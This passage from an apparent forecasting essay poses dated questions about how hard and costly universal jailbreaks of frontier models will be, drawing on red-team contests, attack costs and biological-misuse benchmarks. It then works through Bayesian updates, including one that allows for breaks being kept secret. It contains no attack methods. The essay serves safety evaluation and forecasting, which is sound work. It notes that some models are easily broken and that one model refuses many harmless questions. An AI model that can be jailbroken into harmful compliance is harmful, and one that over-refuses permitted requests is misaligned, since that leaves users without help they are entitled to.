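1. **By 31 December 2027**, will FAR.AI's random search cost more than $1,000 per universal jailbreak for every current flagship from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI? A search that finds none counts as more than $1,000. The baseline is Timm and colleagues' July 2026 figure of $58 for Grok 4.5.
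2. **By 31 December 2028**, will the UK AI Security Institute or a company's system card report that the Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak within 40 working hours, for an Anthropic or OpenAI flagship released that year? The baseline is six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A NO requires a published search that lasted longer than 40 hours. If nobody publishes any times, all bets are void.
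3. **By 31 December 2028**, will Anthropic, OpenAI or the Institute confirm in a published report that somebody found a universal jailbreak in the released version of an Anthropic or OpenAI flagship from that year, however long it took? As a baseline, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported one for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while a 74-hour search of Claude Fable 5.1 found none. A NO requires at least 500 hours of published searching. An unconfirmed claim like the one made in July 2026 doesn't count.
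4. **By 31 December 2028**, will a new OpenAI flagship have at least twice its predecessor's score on Gray Swan's biological benchmark, and be at least one percentage point higher? A higher score means the model is easier to break. The baseline is Gray Swan's 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its successor would have to score at least 5.8%.
5. **By 31 December 2027**, will the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's latest Hazard Hunt, its public red-teaming contest, have a success rate below 0.1% per attempt? The baseline is 0.3%, for GPT-6.1 Terra in November 2026. The contest must have at least 1,000 participants.
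6. **In December 2027**, will any closed model refuse at least 95% of BioTIER's dangerous questions and answer at least 90% of its harmless ones, averaged over the month's published runs? In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% and answered 56.7%, while Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered nearly all. The monthly average smooths out the daily changes in SecureBio's scores.

The next table gives illustrative probabilities of a YES under each outcome.

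| Question | Closure | High plateau | Low plateau | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagship costs over $1,000 | 95% | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Institute breaks a flagship within 40 hours | 2% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Any universal jailbreak confirmed | 5% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| An OpenAI flagship's score doubles | 2% | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| Hardest model below 0.1% | 95% | 75% | 20% | 45% |
| 95% refused and 90% answered on BioTIER | 80% | 65% | 30% | 45% |

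Each question separates some outcomes better than others, so the combination is more informative than any single answer. Suppose the Institute needs more than 40 hours, someone does confirm a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI's score never doubles. If the answers are independent within each outcome, the probability of that combination on a high plateau is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 65%.

It is about 11% under cycling, 8% on a low plateau and 5% under closure.

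A YES on the $1,000 question would be weak evidence, because companies can prepare for attacks they have read about. A NO would be stronger evidence, because it would mean at least one company had left known weaknesses open for over a year.

Chance should hardly affect the Hazard Hunt result. If the 5.7 million attempts in November's totals were spread evenly over 26 models, each model received about 219,000. At a true rate of 0.1%, that would produce about 219 breaks, and chance would typically move the measured rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. A change in who takes part could move the measured rate much more.

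### Predictions already on record

Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* uses Nicholas Carlini's question of when a leading open-weight model will reliably withstand both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Carlini didn't require perfection, and gave Linux and Chrome as examples of software that is reliable enough. But there must be no research paper showing how to break the model, people must generally agree that breaking it is hard, and it must have been out "for a while", which could mean a month or a year.

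In September 2025 the market gave a 22% chance that such a model would exist by the start of 2026, 51% by 2027, 57% by 2028, 76% by 2029 and 83% by 2030. These figures are hard to reconcile. If no such model existed when a year began, the chance of getting one during that year would be 37% in 2026, 12% in 2027 and 44% in 2028:

(51 − 22)/(100 − 22) ≈ 37%, (57 − 51)/(100 − 51) ≈ 12%, (76 − 57)/(100 − 57) ≈ 44%.

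There is no obvious reason for 2027 to be so much less promising than the years on either side. The market had only seven traders, so its prices are weak evidence of what informed people believed.

The traders' 51% also looks far too high with less than a month left. In November 2026, testers got the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to comply with up to 99.4% of harmful requests. Like the forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the traders seem to have overestimated how robust models would become.

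Several researchers doubt that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, written around June 2026, calls an unjailbreakable model an "unattainable ideal". He thinks developers could get closest by combining language models with formal verification and logical reasoning, an approach he also favours for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. The same month, Willison quoted Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who expect defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to reliably tell where each piece of text comes from. They are predicting cycling, but for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

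Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has become more hopeful about defences. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, introduces him as a researcher who had worked on robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic until recently. The host links the change to the rise of reasoning models. That month, FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "every frontier AI model has a price to break", but also that every weakness it had found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

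Goertzel and Gleave could both be right. Goertzel rules out closure, while Gleave's optimism requires only that breaking a model becomes expensive enough.

Davidad's prediction was more useful than any of these because it had a date and could turn out wrong. The claim that jailbreaks will never end can't be proved right at any date. Sceptics could instead give a probability, perhaps 95%, that somebody will confirm a universal jailbreak of a 2028 flagship. Optimists who think the known weaknesses are fixable could bet that every flagship will cost more than $1,000 to break by the end of 2027.

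### How much would a quiet year prove?

If a year passes in which nobody reports a universal jailbreak for two leading models, although people search as hard as they did in 2026, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the four outcomes. The forecaster multiplies each outcome's prior (its probability beforehand) by its likelihood (the chance of such a year if that outcome is true). Dividing each result by the sum of all four gives the new probabilities, called posteriors, which add up to 100%.

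All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the method:

| Outcome | Prior | Chance of a quiet year | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 5% | 95% | 4.75% | 16% |
| High plateau | 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 59% |
| Low plateau | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Cycling | 30% | 20% | 6% | 20% |

The quiet year nearly rules out the low plateau, because somebody would almost certainly have found a low-effort break in that case. The probability of closure triples, but closure remains unlikely because a quiet year is also quite common on a high plateau.

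Now suppose there is a 30% chance that, if anyone did find a break that year, it stayed private. The public could then see a quiet year either because nobody found a break or because somebody did and kept quiet. If L is the chance that nobody found one, the chance of a year that looks quiet is

L + 0.3 × (1 − L).

For the low plateau, this raises the likelihood from 5% to 33.5%.

| Outcome | Prior | Chance that the year looks quiet | Posterior with secrecy | Posterior without secrecy |
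|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 5% | 96.5% | 9% | 16% |
| High plateau | 35% | 65% | 45% | 59% |
| Low plateau | 30% | 33.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Cycling | 30% | 44% | 26% | 20% |

Accounting for secrecy makes the low plateau four times as likely. A quiet year is now only about twice as likely on a high plateau as on a low one, down from ten times. At a 30% secrecy rate, a quiet year can shift the odds between two outcomes by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however hard people search.

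This matters most to a forecaster who starts out pessimistic, for example with priors of 1% for closure, 19% for a high plateau, 50% for a low plateau and 30% for cycling. Without secrecy, the quiet year cuts the probability of a low plateau to 13% and makes a high plateau the most likely outcome, at 50%. With secrecy, the probability of a low plateau falls only to 39%, so it is still the most likely outcome.

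The calculation treats secrecy as all or nothing, which may exaggerate its effect. On a low plateau, many people would have the means to find a break. If five of them found one, and each independently had a 30% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all five would is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. All five are much more likely to keep quiet if they share a reason to, such as a confidentiality agreement that covers everyone in a bounty programme.

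More disclosure would therefore make quiet years more informative. If companies published enough about the reports they receive to cut the chance of a hidden break from 30% to 5%, the first forecaster's posterior for the low plateau would drop from 20% to 9% without any extra red-teaming.
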